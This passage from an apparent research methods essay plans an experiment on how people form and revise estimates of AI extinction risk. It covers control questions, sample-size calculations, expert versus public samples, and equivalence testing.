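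The questions about unrelated risks test for this. If gloom has a loading of 0.40 on the chance of a deadly earthquake, that answer will rise by 0.20, whereas under backward inference it will stay the same. Such a general outlook is plausible because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

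Nuclear war and pandemics would be poor choices for the unrelated questions, because AI could make either more likely. Earthquakes are a better choice. The list should also include a question about technology that has little to do with AI, such as the safety of bridges, in case people are gloomy only about technology. It should include a good outcome too, such as doctors eradicating polio by 2040. Gloom should lower people's estimates of that chance, while a tendency to give bigger numbers after reading "20%" would raise them.

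### How many people the study needs

*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

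| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (panel's figure on estimate) | 63 |
| 0.22 (panel's figure on premises) | 324 |
| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.17 (report on estimate) | 543 |
| 0.08 (report on institutions) | 2,450 |

The study needs 1,568 people to finish, 392 in each of the four groups. A study of that size would probably detect the panel's effect on the premises but miss the report's small effect on institutions, the mixed account's most distinctive prediction. If first and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for each person's first-session answer would cut the requirement by about half, from 392 to 200 per group.

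Comparing one effect with another requires a larger sample. To detect a difference of 0.2 in the panel's effect on a premise between the two question orders, the study would need about 3,100 people in all, before any such adjustment.

A comparison with 11 people per group, the size of each camp in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. If one standard deviation is 2 units of log-odds, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations is like moving everyone in a group from 1% to 10%, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is like moving them from 1% to 1.5%.

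### Experts and the public

Finding enough experts is hard but perhaps not impossible. Field's 111 respondents, divided among four groups, would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.75. But Kestin and Soares mention a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered the extinction question they borrowed. Four groups would then have about 330 each, close to the 392 needed. Including the experiment in the next large survey of this kind is probably the most realistic way to reach experts. Some of them would drop out before the later sessions, though. One commenter on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

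The bigger difficulty is that experts have settled views. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion hardly moved either side in the 2022 tournament, so one sentence about a panel may have no effect. If it moves experts' estimates by only 0.05, their premises would move by 0.035 even under pure backward inference, and detecting that shift would take about 12,800 people per group.

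Asking about invented technologies would avoid this problem. Forty experts could each assess twelve of them and be given a panel's figure for six, chosen at random. That gives 480 judgments, enough to detect a difference of about 0.26 if one person's judgments are otherwise independent. The experimenter could also have a chance event in the story determine a premise, as Dafoe and colleagues did when they made a country's democracy depend on whether an assassin's shot killed its president. For example, a safety law might pass or fail by one vote depending on whether a member's train was late. That changes how well institutions can respond without implying anything about the technology. However, the results would show how experts reason about something new, and they may have formed their estimates of AI risk differently.

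Members of the public are easier to recruit than experts, and their estimates are easier to change, but many of them may have no estimate until someone asks. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the question format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public because most of the experts had already thought about the topics. If someone makes up 10% on the spot and changes it to 15% a minute later, the experiment shows how people form an opinion rather than what sustains an existing one. Careless answers also add noise. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* warns that some of its 300 participants didn't take every question seriously and that some contradicted themselves. One person in the AI Impacts poll rated an argument for AI risk 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

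Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a 10% risk can be shorthand for great uncertainty inside an AI lab, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm, since almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. A panel's figure of 20% is therefore more likely to frighten the public than experts, so the questions about unrelated risks matter most in a public sample. Fewer people are now new to the question, so the experimenter should also ask in the first session whether participants already had an estimate, and compare those who did with those who didn't.

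### Showing that nothing moved

The forward and disposition accounts both predict that some answers won't change. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that an answer stayed the same, because the study may have been too small to detect a change.

No statistical method can prove that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but an *equivalence test* can show that it is too small to matter. Researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter. For back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, that might be 9 millimetres, the change at which patients say they feel slightly better. They then test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, a pair of one-sided tests, which gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies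 entirely within the chosen limits.

Suppose the limits are −0.20 and 0.20, and the panel's figure shifts belief in the institutions premise by 0.03. With 392 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.15, so the experimenter can say that any effect is smaller than 0.20. With 11 per group, it runs from about −0.71 to 0.77, which is compatible with strong backward inference, none, or a large effect in the wrong direction.

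The limits should depend on how far the estimate moved. If it rose by 0.50, a limit of 0.20 would still allow each premise to move 40% as far, which is too much to call negligible. A limit of 0.10 would be more convincing, but the study would need about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting it when the true effect is zero.

### What to check before believing the results

A reader should first check whether the panel's figure changed people's estimates and whether the report changed their view of alignment. If not, there was no reason to expect the other answers to change. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, not only the people whose estimate or view changed.

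The reader should then look for leaked evidence. The exact texts should be public, along with participants' answers about unrelated risks and about what they thought the panel knew. Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of this problem in only 14% of the scenario experiments they reviewed, so even a careful paper is worth checking.

The researchers should also have registered their hypotheses, sample size, equivalence limits and rule for handling zeros before collecting data. Four kinds of answer, two later sessions, two question orders and two camps give 32 possible comparisons for each manipulation. Even if a manipulation had no effect, one or two of its comparisons would be statistically significant on average.

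Finally, the paper should report results for optimists and pessimists separately. In the invented results, the panel's figure moved the institutions premise by 0.22 on average. That could mean that everyone reasons partly backward, but it could equally mean that the premise moved by 0.35 in one group and 0.09 in the other. Anyone accusing one side of rationalizing would need the average for each group, and enough people in each to show that the two averages differ.
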